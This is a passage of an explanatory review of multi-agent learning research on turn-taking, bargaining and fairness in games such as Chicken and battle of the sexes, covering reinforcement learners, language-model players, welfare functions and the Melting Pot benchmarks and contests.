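A player never gains by breaking the turn-taking rule, however little the player cares about the future, because each round of the pattern is a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. Turn-taking therefore remains an equilibrium even when both players know which round is the last. Cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is more fragile because it depends on the prospect of later rounds.

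A player can gain by deviating from turn-taking under other rules and payoffs. Suppose a Chicken player alternates with a tit-for-tat partner under Leibo and colleagues' payoffs. If the player yields on its turn to go straight, the partner copies it in the next round, and both can then yield in every round. The player gives up one point now but then gets 3 per round instead of alternating between 1 and 4. It gains overall if it values the next round more than half as much as the current one, and the partner gains too.

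### Why learners may miss it

An agent that remembers the last round can learn a separate response to each outcome. In Chicken, a pair of agents needs to settle who goes straight next after player 1 has gone straight alone, and who does after player 2 has. It could be either player in each case, so there are four possible combinations. In two of them, the same player always goes straight, whichever player went straight last. In the third, whoever went straight last does so again, so the first player to go straight alone keeps doing so. The players alternate only in the fourth.

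If short-sighted learners settled the two cases independently and by chance, about a quarter of pairs would alternate. Neural networks might alternate less often, because a habit learned in one case can carry over to the other.

Fixed roles are also hard to leave once agents are getting rewards from them. The yielder would gain from turn-taking, but the other player's average reward would fall from 5 to 3.5. Agents also rarely try swapping roles while exploring. If each picks a random action 10% of the time, both reverse their usual moves in only 0.25% of rounds. When that happens, the player that usually goes straight gets 2 instead of 5.

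An alternating agent can also learn to stop alternating if its partner always goes straight. In Chicken, an agent that follows the one-round rule averages 0.67 against such a partner, but could earn 2 by always yielding. The partner averages 1.67 while the agent follows the rule and 5 once the agent always yields. An agent that learns from its own rewards will therefore tend to switch to yielding, even though both would have done reasonably well by alternating.

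### Experiments with simple learners

*Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011) tested M-Qubed, an algorithm that bases its choices on the players' recent moves. It starts with high estimates of every action's value, which makes it more likely to try them all, and switches to a safe strategy if its losses grow too large.

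Their clearest test of turn-taking was the Offset game, where a player gets 1 for claiming a prize alone and 0 otherwise. Two copies of M-Qubed that remembered one round did not consistently learn to take turns. With a longer memory, they did, and so did copies of Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning method. One round of memory is enough to take turns, so the extra memory must have helped the agents learn to do it.

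The results for battle of the sexes, which Crandall and Goodrich call the "Coordination Game", are harder to interpret. When the players match, one earns 1 and the other 0.5, and the score compares each player's earnings with a fair split. A pair averages 1 whether it alternates or always matches on the same option, because in the second case the players score 1.18 and 0.82.

Crandall and Goodrich also held a tournament of 17 algorithms. In battle of the sexes, the algorithms that kept playing for their own highest payoff did best. The winner, which chooses its best reply to the partner's past moves, averaged 0.94 per round. M-Qubed came 11th with 0.67. Being ready to compromise can therefore greatly reduce an agent's payoff when its partners won't compromise.

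In *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, two copies of a planning agent learned to alternate in battle of the sexes but had trouble breaking symmetry in Chicken. Unlike in battle of the sexes, identical agents in Chicken need a reason to act differently. Making one copy look further ahead broke the symmetry, but that copy became the dominant player.

*Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners* (Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla, 2019) studied Battle of the Exes, a game in which two players choose between a large and a small reward and get nothing if they choose the same one. The one-shot version is equivalent to battle of the sexes with one player's options relabelled. Each agent was an independent Q-learner that remembered only the last outcome.

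Ordinary Q-learners could always learn to take turns in this version, but only if they weighted future rewards almost as heavily as immediate ones (a discount factor above 0.995) and trained for more than 100,000 rounds. People needed about 25 rounds in an earlier experiment. Valuing future rewards may help because a learner in the worse role has to accept some failed rounds before its partner gives way. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla describe this result as preliminary.

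### Equal shares are not proof of turn-taking

Many studies measure turn-taking by counting how often each player gets the large reward and dividing the smaller count by the larger. The result is 1 if both players get the large reward equally often, regardless of order, so a pair can score high without taking turns. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *The Coordination Gap* that pairs choosing at random scored 0.97.

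They propose scores that take order into account. In their main score for two players, they score each pair of consecutive rounds 1 if each player wins once, 0.25 if the same player wins both, 0.22 if one round is a tie, and 0 if both are ties. They use it in the Honey-Jar Game, where agents race for a prize, only a sole winner gets the full reward, and nobody gets anything if all arrive together.

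Pairs of Q-learners that could see who won the previous round had an average score of 0.32, compared with 0.49 for random play. This means that each player won once in at most 32% of consecutive pairs of rounds. Larger groups also scored below random play, with ten learners scoring 0.05 compared with 0.11.

These results are discouraging, but they do not carry over directly to Chicken or battle of the sexes. A player that holds back in the Honey-Jar Game gets nothing, the same as in a full tie, but the disadvantaged player in either reference game gets 2 instead of 0. The pairs also trained for only 1,000 episodes, about a hundredth as many as Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla's learners needed.

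Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested a deep Q-network with three agents, which scored 0.13 compared with 0.36 for random play. The agents' only input was their positions in the race, which reset every episode. A fixed policy that receives the same starting positions every time cannot adjust to whose turn it is, although Papadopoulos and colleagues claim that agents could represent perfect rotation with this input. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether deep learners with memory would discover turn-taking.

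Another of their scores implies that at least 41% of the deep learners' scored episodes had no sole winner, which suggests that frequent ties were a large part of the problem.

### Other evidence from deep learning

Melting Pot's average scores don't show whether any agent learned to alternate with the tit-for-tat bots in Chicken. The suite's designers wrote about a related behaviour, the sharing of harvests, that they had "never seen agents spontaneously learn such a behavior". This is an informal observation about a different game, but it comes from people who have trained many agents.

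In Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiment with small language models, the ordinary learners also settled into fixed roles instead of taking turns. Taking turns would have given each pair the same total and divided it equally.

The learners in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* could base each choice in Chicken on the previous two rounds. If the published strategy probabilities are averages over rounds, no group strictly alternated, because players who strictly alternate choose each action half the time.

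### Language models that follow or break a pattern

Prompted language models face a different task from agents trained by reinforcement. A prompted model is given the rules and the history of play and picks an option. Its weights do not change between rounds. Its training data may include descriptions of people taking turns, so if it starts alternating after a few rounds, that would not show that it discovered the pattern from rewards.

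In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, GPT-4 played ten rounds of battle of the sexes against a bot that alternated between the two options. When both players chose the same option, the one who preferred it got 10 points and the other got 7. GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time, so it matched the bot in only half the rounds and scored 50 points. Alternating with the bot would have raised its own score to 85.

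GPT-4 still did not alternate when the researchers changed the names and order of the options, the units of the payoffs and the story around the game. It could nevertheless predict the bot's moves. Its predictions were correct from round 5 onwards when the prompt asked for them, and from round 3 when GPT-4 only observed the game.

GPT-4 started alternating in round 5 when the prompt told it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, which the researchers call "social chain-of-thought" prompting. They also had 195 people play against GPT-4, which was prompted this way for some of them but not for others. With the prompting, people and GPT-4 made matching choices more often, and the people scored higher.

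The bot set the turn-taking pattern, including who went first, so this experiment tested whether GPT-4 would join in, not whether two models would start taking turns on their own. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and its results may not apply to current models.

*FAIRGAME* (2025) compared newer models in repeated battle of the sexes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end, GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, Mistral Large did worse, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. These results measure how often the players chose the same option, so a pair that always picked one player's favourite would score as well as a pair that took turns.

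Sinishaw and colleagues' 2026 tests included newer models such as GPT-5.6 Luna, but their Chicken game lasted one round, so the players could not take turns. Comparing the two generations would require a repeated game and a record of who got the larger payoff in each round.

### What makes turn-taking easier

Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla made turn-taking appear sooner by changing what the agents learned from. They subtracted a penalty from an agent's reward whenever it had earned less than its partner over the last two rounds:

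adjusted reward = reward − α × max(0, partner's last two rewards − own last two rewards).

Suppose α is 0.5 and a pair in the reference battle of the sexes always picks Bach. Over two rounds, player 1 earns 6 and player 2 earns 4, so player 2's adjusted reward is 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 per round. If they alternate, both earn 5 over two rounds and neither is penalized. The adjustment lowers the reward for the worse role without changing the reward for alternating.

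Across 100 pairs trained for 10,000 rounds, this penalty moved the measure of equality towards 1. That measure was the simple ratio, which ignores the order in which agents got the large reward. It was also set to 1 if neither agent got the large reward, and some pairs may have tied indefinitely. The result is therefore good evidence that the penalty reduced one-sided conventions, but weaker evidence of strict alternation.

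Judging a whole cycle instead of a single round may also help agents learn to take turns. *How individuals learn to take turns* models people who repeatedly choose between two routes. A simulated player remembers the last outcome. When the same situation comes up again, the player changes its response with some probability if its average payoff since the last such situation is below its recent average. When two players alternate, this comparison includes both the good turn and the bad one, so a player has less reason to abandon the pattern after a bad turn.

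A shared random signal can determine which agent goes first, or replace turn-taking. Patil and colleagues' random ranking could serve as this signal in Chicken, but they tested it only with shared rewards, so it is unclear whether agents would follow the ranking when it gave them the worse role.

A single message about who goes first could also establish turn-taking, but language models do not always benefit from communication. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Llama 4 agents playing battle of the sexes in English and Arabic often did slightly better without messages, especially in one-shot games. The study measured the players' total reward, which is the same for turn-taking and a fixed convention, so it does not show whether messages led players to share the reward more equally.

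People took turns more often in a version of Battle of the Exes where players can watch each other approach the rewards and change direction. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla's ordinary Q-learners instead kept switching direction to delay the decision, so the researchers had to limit the length of each round. The delays disappeared when the researchers added the penalty for earning less.

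## What if the agents disagree about which split is fair?

Taking turns divides the gain equally in the reference games, but in an asymmetric game it can give one player twice as much as the other. The players may then disagree about whether taking turns is fair, which Stastny and colleagues call normative disagreement. They argue that such disagreement can stop separately trained agents from cooperating even if each follows a reasonable principle. Their experiments show this clearly in a small matrix game and less clearly in a grid world.

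### Three answers to one game

Their main example is the asymmetric battle of the sexes mentioned earlier.

| Asymmetric battle of the sexes | Player 2 picks Bach | Player 2 picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose a shared coin sends both players to Bach with probability x and to Stravinsky otherwise. Player 1's average payoff is 2 + 2x and player 2's is 2 − x. Each welfare function, or rule for ranking outcomes, implies a best value of x.

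| Welfare function | What it maximises here | Best x | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum, 4 + x | 1 | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | The smaller payoff, 2 − x | 0 | 2, 2 |
| Nash | The product, (2 + 2x)(2 − x) | 1/2 | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Both payoffs, as equal fractions of the players' best possible payoffs (4 and 2) | 1/2 | 3, 1.5 |

The Nash product is 4.5 if the players choose the concert with a fair coin, and 4 if they settle on either concert outright. All the welfare functions except the utilitarian one measure payoffs relative to what the players get if bargaining fails, which is zero here.

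The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions can give different splits. If a match on Bach paid 5 and 0.5 instead of 4 and 1, the players would choose Bach a third of the time under the Nash function, for average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, they would choose it four ninths of the time, for 3.33 and 1.33. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses these two functions as its example of how agents can disagree about fairness even though they know each other's payoffs.

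There are arguments for each of the four functions, but none has all five properties that Stastny and colleagues list as desirable. The sum and the smaller payoff both depend on the units of reward. If player 2's designer tripled all its rewards, a match on Bach would give the players 4 and 3 and a match on Stravinsky 2 and 6, so the sum would be larger at Stravinsky. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions would still choose a fair coin. But under the Nash function, a player can end up worse off when more becomes available to everyone, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky answer can depend on options that nobody would choose.

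### Why symmetric games avoid the dispute

Stastny and colleagues require welfare functions to be impartial, meaning that swapping the two players' payoffs does not change how an outcome ranks. This rules out some efficient equilibria. Suppose the two concerts give payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). Under an impartial function, (1, 11) ranks the same as (11, 1), and both players would do better with (15, 10) than with (11, 1), so (1, 11) is ruled out. Player 2 may still insist on its 11, but cannot justify it with an impartial principle.

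In a symmetric game, a fair shared coin is the best choice under every impartial welfare function. In the reference battle of the sexes, the coin gives each player an expected payoff of 2.5. No arrangement gives the worse-off player more than that, raises the total above 5, or increases the product of the two payoffs. Designers with different principles can therefore agree on the coin.

However, agents can maximise the sum without using the coin, because always choosing Bach also gives a total of 5. Two agents that maximise only the sum could therefore settle on different concerts. Stastny and colleagues say that unmodified LOLA agents, which take account of how their partner learns, would also fail to coordinate in the symmetric game. They study the asymmetric game because agents can still disagree over principles there, even with a shared coin.

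### A tit-for-tat agent with a chosen goal

Stastny and colleagues adapted approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) to give agents explicit principles. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) introduced amTFT for games in which no single move amounts to cooperating or defecting.

An amTFT agent first learns two policies. It learns to cooperate by training both players on the sum of their rewards, and to defect by training each player on its own reward. When it meets a partner, it starts with the cooperative policy and checks each of the partner's moves. It calculates

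debit = partner's expected return after its actual move − partner's expected return after the cooperative move

and keeps a running total. If the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for k turns and then returns to cooperation. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than it gained.

Lerer and Peysakhovich left open how players should split the gains from cooperation. They pointed out that the same algorithm would work with an objective other than the sum. Stastny and colleagues trained some agents on the sum and others on an inequity-averse function:

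sum of payoffs − β × (average gap between the players' recent rewards).

In the asymmetric battle of the sexes, the inequity-averse function gives Bach a score of 5 − 3β and Stravinsky a score of 4, if we ignore the averaging of recent rewards. Stravinsky therefore scores higher when β is above 1/3.

They also made the agent punish by trying to minimize its partner's reward instead of pursuing its own. It calculates the debit from immediate rewards because long simulations of future play often made it detect defection where there was none.

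### Four games and one score

Stastny and colleagues trained LOLA and amTFT agents in four games. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game each have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player each get 1 point for any coin they pick up, but lose 2 when the other player takes a coin of their colour. Their combined score is highest when each takes only coins of its own colour.

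The other two games, the repeated asymmetric battle of the sexes and a new Coin Game, are asymmetric bargaining problems. In the Coin Game, a "Cooperation coin" and a "Disagreement coin" appear at the same time. The players can collect the Cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and one of them gains more from it. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the Disagreement coin. The players get the largest total payoff by always collecting the Cooperation coin, but their payoffs are more equal if the player who gains less from it sometimes takes a Disagreement coin.

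They tested the agents in self-play and in cross-play, where some partners had trained on the same welfare function and some on a different one. To compare the games, they used a normalised score:

score = highest value of (w − w at breakdown) / (best possible w − w at breakdown), over the welfare functions w in the experiment.

In the asymmetric battle of the sexes, a pair scores 1 if it always meets at Bach, which maximises the sum of payoffs, or always meets at Stravinsky, which maximises the inequity-averse function. A pair that never meets scores 0. The score therefore measures whether the agents reached an outcome that at least one principle supports. It does not show which player gave way, so a pair can score high even if only one player conceded.

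### Cooperation breaks down in the matrix game

In cross-play, where agents from separate runs are paired, the agents still cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game. In the bargaining games, their score fell slightly when they had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones.

*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, reports average payoffs from an earlier version of the matrix experiment, with 40 training runs.

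| Agents in the asymmetric battle of the sexes | Self-play, players 1 and 2 | Cross-play, players 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 2.69, 1.34 | 1.30, 0.70 |
| amTFT, both maximise the sum | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| amTFT, both averse to inequity | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| amTFT, one of each | None | 0.00, 0.00 |

Most pairs of LOLA agents that trained together always met at Bach, always met at Stravinsky, or alternated. Agents from different runs often had incompatible strategies, and when paired they earned slightly less on average than the 1.5 and 0.75 that two players choosing at random would get. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents from separate runs still cooperated.

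When amTFT agents had different welfare functions, one went to Bach and the other to Stravinsky in every round. Neither punished the other, because a player that misses its partner gains nothing and so has no debit. They also had no way to adjust. They failed in the same way regardless of which player had which function.

The zero payoffs illustrate the problem well but are little evidence of how often it would occur. Stastny and colleagues trained each agent for a particular outcome and gave it no way to change course, so failure was almost inevitable. The LOLA result is stronger evidence that the problem can arise without deliberate design, since nobody told those agents which concert to favour. However, it shows agents with incompatible conventions rather than different principles. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, so the researchers assigned one to each pair afterwards based on its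 payoffs.

Stastny and colleagues also discarded some runs, which affects the comparison. In the asymmetric battle of the sexes, they excluded amTFT agents that were trained on the sum but learned to meet at Stravinsky instead of Bach. Suppose that this happened in 20% of runs. With those agents included, 32% of cross-play pairs trained on the sum would have failed to meet, and 20% of pairs with different welfare functions would have met at Stravinsky. Excluding them makes agents with the same function look more compatible and agents with different functions look less so. This is reasonable for isolating the effect of a principle, but it overstates how reliably the choice of welfare function determines what an agent learns.

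### A lopsided result in the Coin Game

In the asymmetric Coin Game, amTFT agents had these cross-play scores. "Either" means that the agent could switch between the two welfare functions using a method described below.

| | Second agent: sum | Second agent: inequity-averse | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First agent: inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
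| **First agent: either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the two agents maximised different functions, they scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other. The average of 0.52 is misleading, because the first pairing nearly always failed and the second did better than two agents that both maximised the sum.

Stastny and colleagues do not explain this gap, but the rules suggest a reason. Suppose the first agent gains more than its partner from the Cooperation coin. If the first agent maximises the sum of their rewards, it expects its partner to leave the Disagreement coin alone. An inequity-averse partner sometimes takes that coin to even out the rewards. The first agent counts this as defection and punishes it, and the pair then collects few coins of any kind.

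In the reverse arrangement, the first agent would let its partner take some Disagreement coins, but the partner maximises the sum and has no incentive to collect them, so both keep collecting the Cooperation coin. On this explanation, the agents get along here because each follows the principle that favours the other, and they clash when each follows the one that favours itself. In the matrix game, two agents that favour each other also fail, because they still go to different concerts.

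This explanation fits the paper's observation that amTFT agents in the game punished some moves that served an impartial welfare function. Recording which coins each agent took and when it was punished would test the explanation directly.

The LOLA agents provide little further evidence of normative disagreement. Most of them learned fairly equal outcomes in this game. Stastny and colleagues labelled the ones slightly closer to the largest sum as "utilitarian", but the difference was small and caused little additional failure in cross-play. The researchers also discarded runs in which neither agent learned to pick up coins. The grid-world evidence therefore comes mainly from amTFT, particularly the pairing that scored 0.12.

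### Switching principles before punishing

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive agents. They define a norm as a set of compliant policies, a rule for detecting violations, and policies for punishing them. A norm-adaptive agent can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far.

Their version of amTFT starts with one welfare function from a set of acceptable ones. If its partner's behaviour fits a different welfare function, the agent draws a new one from its own set. It punishes only if the partner appears to be defecting. The order matters because an agent that checked for defection first could punish a partner for following another reasonable principle.

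In the matrix game, agents failed to coordinate only if their sets had no function in common. In the Coin Game, the worst pairing improved from 0.12 to 0.69 when the second agent could use either function, and to 0.91 when the first could. However, some pairings that already worked did slightly worse. For example, when the first agent changed from inequity-averse to flexible, its score with a sum-maximising partner fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

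How quickly two flexible agents agree depends on how likely they are to draw each function. Suppose both accept either function and draw again after every mismatch. If each function is equally likely, they fail once on average before they agree. If each agent draws its own favourite 90% of the time and their favourites differ, they agree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 per attempt, so they fail between four and five times on average.

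A stubborn agent does much better against a partner that draws evenly. If it draws its own favourite 90% of the time, the pair still fails only once on average before agreeing, but 90% of agreements are on its favourite. The even-handed partner makes agreement quick but usually ends up with the outcome it likes less.

### Flexibility is a game of Chicken

In the 2021 draft, the agents announce which welfare functions they accept before they play. If their sets overlap, the program picks one of the shared functions at random and both agents follow it. If the sets don't overlap, each agent follows its default policy. The two functions are the sum, which leads to Bach, and an inequity-averse function, which leads to Stravinsky. Player 1 can accept both or only the sum, and Player 2 can accept both or only the inequity-averse function. Their payoffs are as follows.

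| | Player 2 accepts both | Player 2 insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each agent's payoffs are ordered as in Chicken. Accepting both functions is like yielding, and insisting on one is like going straight. Two agents that accept both do well together, but either could gain by insisting. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent insists a third of the time, so both insist and fail to agree in about 11% of games.

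Stastny and colleagues argue that adding functions to an agent's set leaves both players at least as well off if the set still includes the agent's original function. This can be true against an inflexible partner, but it is not true in general. In the table, if player 2 accepts both functions, player 1's payoff falls from 4 to 3 when player 1 becomes flexible.

In a pure coordination game, flexibility does not put a player at this disadvantage, because the players do not care which option they agree on. Communication helps the players in the table reach an agreement, but a player can still gain by announcing that it will accept only one option.

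In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, the goal is for agents to resist exploitation but still cooperate when they have different ideas of fairness. Stastny and colleagues show that these two aims conflict.

### How much can an unexploitable agent concede?

They derive a limit that applies when each norm is a Nash equilibrium if both players follow it. Suppose player 1 follows norm A and player 2 follows norm B. If both followed B, player 1 could not gain by switching to its A policy. So against a partner that follows B, player 1 earns no more with its A policy than it would by following B too. The same reasoning applies to player 2. If V₁ and V₂ are the players' payoffs, then

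V₁(A, B) ≤ V₁(B, B)

V₂(A, B) ≤ V₂(A, A).

In the asymmetric battle of the sexes, let A be always meeting at Bach and B always meeting at Stravinsky. Player 1 then averages at most 2 per round and player 2 at most 1. They could reach these payoffs by meeting at Bach in a third of rounds, meeting at Stravinsky in another third, and missing each other in the rest. Choosing the concert with a fair coin flip each round would give them averages of 3 and 1.5.

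The limit follows from the need to deter exploitation, because an agent that exceeds it gives its partner a reason to hold out. Suppose player 1's Bach policy were so accommodating that player 2 could average more than 1 by insisting on Stravinsky. Player 2 would then do better by insisting than by going along with Bach, so the Bach norm would no longer be an equilibrium.

Stastny and colleagues make the stronger claim that each player gets no more than the lower of its two payoffs under A and B. Their argument establishes this only if each player follows the norm it prefers. Suppose instead that player 1 follows the Stravinsky norm and player 2 the Bach norm. Player 1 starts at Stravinsky but switches permanently to Bach if player 2 goes to Bach in the first round. This policy is still part of an equilibrium at Stravinsky, because player 2 would lose by triggering the switch. The players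 miss each other in the first round and then always meet at Bach. Over a long game, player 1 averages nearly 4, although the lower of its two payoffs is 2.

The tradeoff therefore arises when a partner asks for more than the agent's own norm allows. An agent can safely give way to a partner who asks for less. This fits the Coin Game result, where each agent's principle may have favoured the other agent in the pairing that scored 0.92.

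Agents can also do much worse than the limit. Stastny and colleagues prove that if each agent responds to any departure from its norm with the harshest permanent punishment, each can end up with no more than the lowest payoff its partner can force on it. In the example, player 1 punishes by always going to Bach and player 2 by always going to Stravinsky. Both were already doing this by insisting on their own principles, so punishment would look the same and both would get zero.

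*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies how to avoid such low payoffs. Each player submits a program that can read the other program's code and renegotiate when their plans clash. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, renegotiation guarantees each player at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In this example, that is 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, the same as the limit above. The paper also proves that renegotiation cannot guarantee more. Renegotiation can therefore protect agents from total failure, but it does not settle which efficient outcome they should choose.

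### If agents do not know each other's rewards

The experiments also assume that each agent has access to its partner's rewards. An amTFT agent needs them to calculate debits and to work out which welfare function its partner is following. Companies that deploy competing systems may not want to reveal those systems' rewards.

The agents may also have a reason to lie about their rewards. If two agents agree to maximise the sum, player 2 can change the choice from Bach to Stravinsky by claiming that its rewards are more than twice their true size. Agreeing on a principle is therefore not enough if the agents can't check each other's reported rewards. Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions, a player can't change the choice by multiplying all its rewards by the same amount, but it could still misreport one outcome relative to another.

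*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI negotiators could make commitments based on values instead of revealing their utility functions or source code. It leaves open how to stop agents from falsely claiming to hold a principle. This is a serious gap, since an agent that falsely claimed to be inflexible would gain against any partner that gives way.

Agents could instead infer their partner's principle from its behaviour, but this has limits too. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) proves that in some repeated games, every learning strategy has some adaptive partner that will hold the player's average payoff below that of the best fixed option. The theorem does not rule out success with the partners an agent is likely to meet, but it suggests that a more powerful learner would still need assumptions about who those partners are.

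### Later work on unequal agents

A later paper, *Fairness over Equality*, tests what happens when agents with different reward scales use the same rule for comparing rewards. In one version of Harvest, a game in which ten agents gather apples that can run out, half earned 0.5 per apple and half earned 1.5. With a standard penalty for unequal rewards, the low-reward agents stopped moving. With another fairness rule, they used a beam to remove high-reward agents from the game, which narrowed the gap. In both cases, the rule treated a difference in reward scales as if it were unfair behaviour.

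The researchers' solution was to compare how well each agent was doing within its own range, along with two other changes:

adjusted reward = (recent reward − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far).

The combined method led to more cooperation, and the attacks aimed at high-reward agents disappeared.

Dividing each player's payoffs by its best possible payoff would similarly turn the asymmetric battle of the sexes into a symmetric game, where a match on Bach gives 1 and 0.5 and a match on Stravinsky gives 0.5 and 1. A fair coin is then optimal under every impartial welfare function. But the designers would first have to agree on this scaling. A designer who wants to maximise the unscaled sum would object, because player 1's payoff would fall from 4 to 3. The agents in *Fairness over Equality* always trained with others that used the same rule, so the experiments do not test this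 kind of disagreement.

*Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) also starts from an agreed procedure. It studies two agents that choose routes through a network and can benefit by cooperating along the way. A shared mechanism coordinates them, and the paper compares the same four welfare functions for selecting an outcome. The mechanism avoids mismatched choices only once both agents accept it and the function it uses.

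Language models may bring their own ideas of fairness to such games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) found that, without communication, models chose the same option in only 47% of battle-of-the-sexes scenarios, about as often as random choice would produce. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) varied how unequal two agents were in a game where their combined actions set a price. When their valuations differed slightly, the agents acted alike, even though one could have gained in the short run by acting differently. When the difference was large, they switched abruptly to acting in their own interest. This suggests that a tendency towards equal treatment may help language models cooperate when their positions are similar but not when they differ greatly. The experiment did not pair models that followed different welfare functions, so it does not show whether they could resolve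 a dispute over principles.

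## Do these games capture the conflict over shares that social dilemma benchmarks leave out?

Chicken and battle of the sexes test whose terms agents cooperate on, which the usual definition of a two-player social dilemma nearly excludes. But both games leave out most of the reasons well-informed parties end up in damaging conflicts, such as private information about what each side would accept.

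Stastny and colleagues argued in 2021 that most mixed-motive games in multi-agent learning have a single cooperative outcome that all players can accept. Designers can then build agents that cooperate with each other without consulting one another, because they all mean the same thing by "cooperate". Such games test whether agents cooperate, but hardly test how they divide the gain. They list some exceptions, including the board game Diplomacy and earlier negotiation experiments, but note that the agents in those experiments had not trained independently of each other.

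### What the benchmarks contain

The claim that social dilemma benchmarks leave out conflict over shares doesn't fit Melting Pot well. At least five of the 21 substrates in its 2021 version involved such a conflict: Chicken, Bach or Stravinsky, Allelopathic Harvest and two versions of Territory. The table lists the clearest cases in Melting Pot 2.0, based on the rules that Agapiou and colleagues give.

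| Substrate | What all players gain from | What they can disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken (two versions) | Avoiding a crash | Who yields |
| Bach or Stravinsky (two versions) | Choosing the same concert | Which concert |
| Allelopathic Harvest | Planting mostly one colour | Which colour, and who plants it |
| Territory (three versions) | Leaving walls and players unharmed | Where the borders run |
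| Fruit Market | Trading apples for bananas | The price |
| Gift Refinements | Passing on tokens, which triples them | How many tokens to give back |
| Clean Up | A clean river, which makes apples grow | Who does the cleaning |

These are 11 of more than 50 substrates, so the suite does include conflict over shares, but only in a minority of its games. Clean Up is a surprising example because researchers usually treat it as a standard social dilemma. It has seven players, and apples grow fastest when two of them clean at the same time. Any of 21 pairs could do the cleaning, but each player would rather be one of the five who eat. The players can share the work by taking turns, but they have to agree on a rota.

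Territory comes closest to a real dispute over shares. Players paint walls in their own colour, and each painted wall gives its owner a reward at random, about once every 100 steps. Two hits from a beam destroy a wall permanently, and two hits on a player remove that player for the rest of the episode. In one version, players start in separate rooms, which suggests an obvious division. In another, they start around the edge of a maze that changes every episode, so they have to settle new borders each time without being able to talk.

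A substrate can also contain a conflict that its test scenarios remove. In Gift Refinements, two players can turn one token into nine and split them five to four, or much less evenly. But the generous bots in the scenarios keep giving even if they get nothing back, so the tested agent doesn't need to agree on a split. In two of the four Fruit Market scenarios, one farmer joins 11 bots that already trade at a settled price. The farmer does best by accepting that price, and learns little about bargaining over a new one.

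In the 2021 Melting Pot paper, Leibo and colleagues grouped Bach or Stravinsky, their battle-of-the-sexes game, with games in which shared interests outweigh conflicting ones. The later report describes the game as a tension between the group's reward and fairness between individuals, which is closer to the question of shares.

### Which games the contests used

Including these games in a suite matters less if researchers mostly use other parts of it. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that attracted more than 600 participants. It used four substrates: the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest and the version of Territory with separate rooms. Neither Chicken nor Bach or Stravinsky was among them.

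However, the organisers name bargaining problems as one kind of mixed-motive problem and list "stubbornness" and "bargaining" among the behaviours that Allelopathic Harvest might produce. Judging by the rules described above, three of the four substrates involve some conflict over shares.

Stastny and colleagues' criticism applies better to the scoring. The organisers ranked teams by Melting Pot's main score, the average reward of the tested agents, which ignores how the players divide the rewards. They used the sum of all players' rewards to decide which behaviour counts as cooperative. They acknowledge that other welfare functions are possible and say they chose the sum for simplicity.

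Eight of the 23 teams in the final round beat the best published baseline, but high-scoring teams often left the bots with low rewards. The winning team used hand-written rules for each substrate, including ways to tell its own agents from the bots. In one video from Territory, two submitted agents removed the only bot from the game and then shared the land peacefully.

Skill at one kind of conflict also did little to raise a team's overall rank. Trivedi and colleagues estimated the abilities of eight teams, and a low-ranked team did best in Allelopathic Harvest. The organisers concluded that they should have used several measures of social welfare and ranked teams separately on each substrate.

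A successor contest in 2024 used language-model agents instead of trained game-players. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five text-based settings, at least three of which involve conflict over shares. In one, contestants on a reality show discuss and then play several games, including Chicken. In another, friends with different favourite pubs try to spend the evening together, which is a group version of battle of the sexes. In a third, merchants haggle over prices in several rounds of offers.

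The criticism applies almost exactly to that contest's scoring protocol. The designers decide in advance which strategies are cooperative, and an agent's score depends on the proportion of players who use them together. Smith and colleagues say that this lets them avoid comparing one player's welfare with another's, but measuring who got the better deal requires some such comparison.

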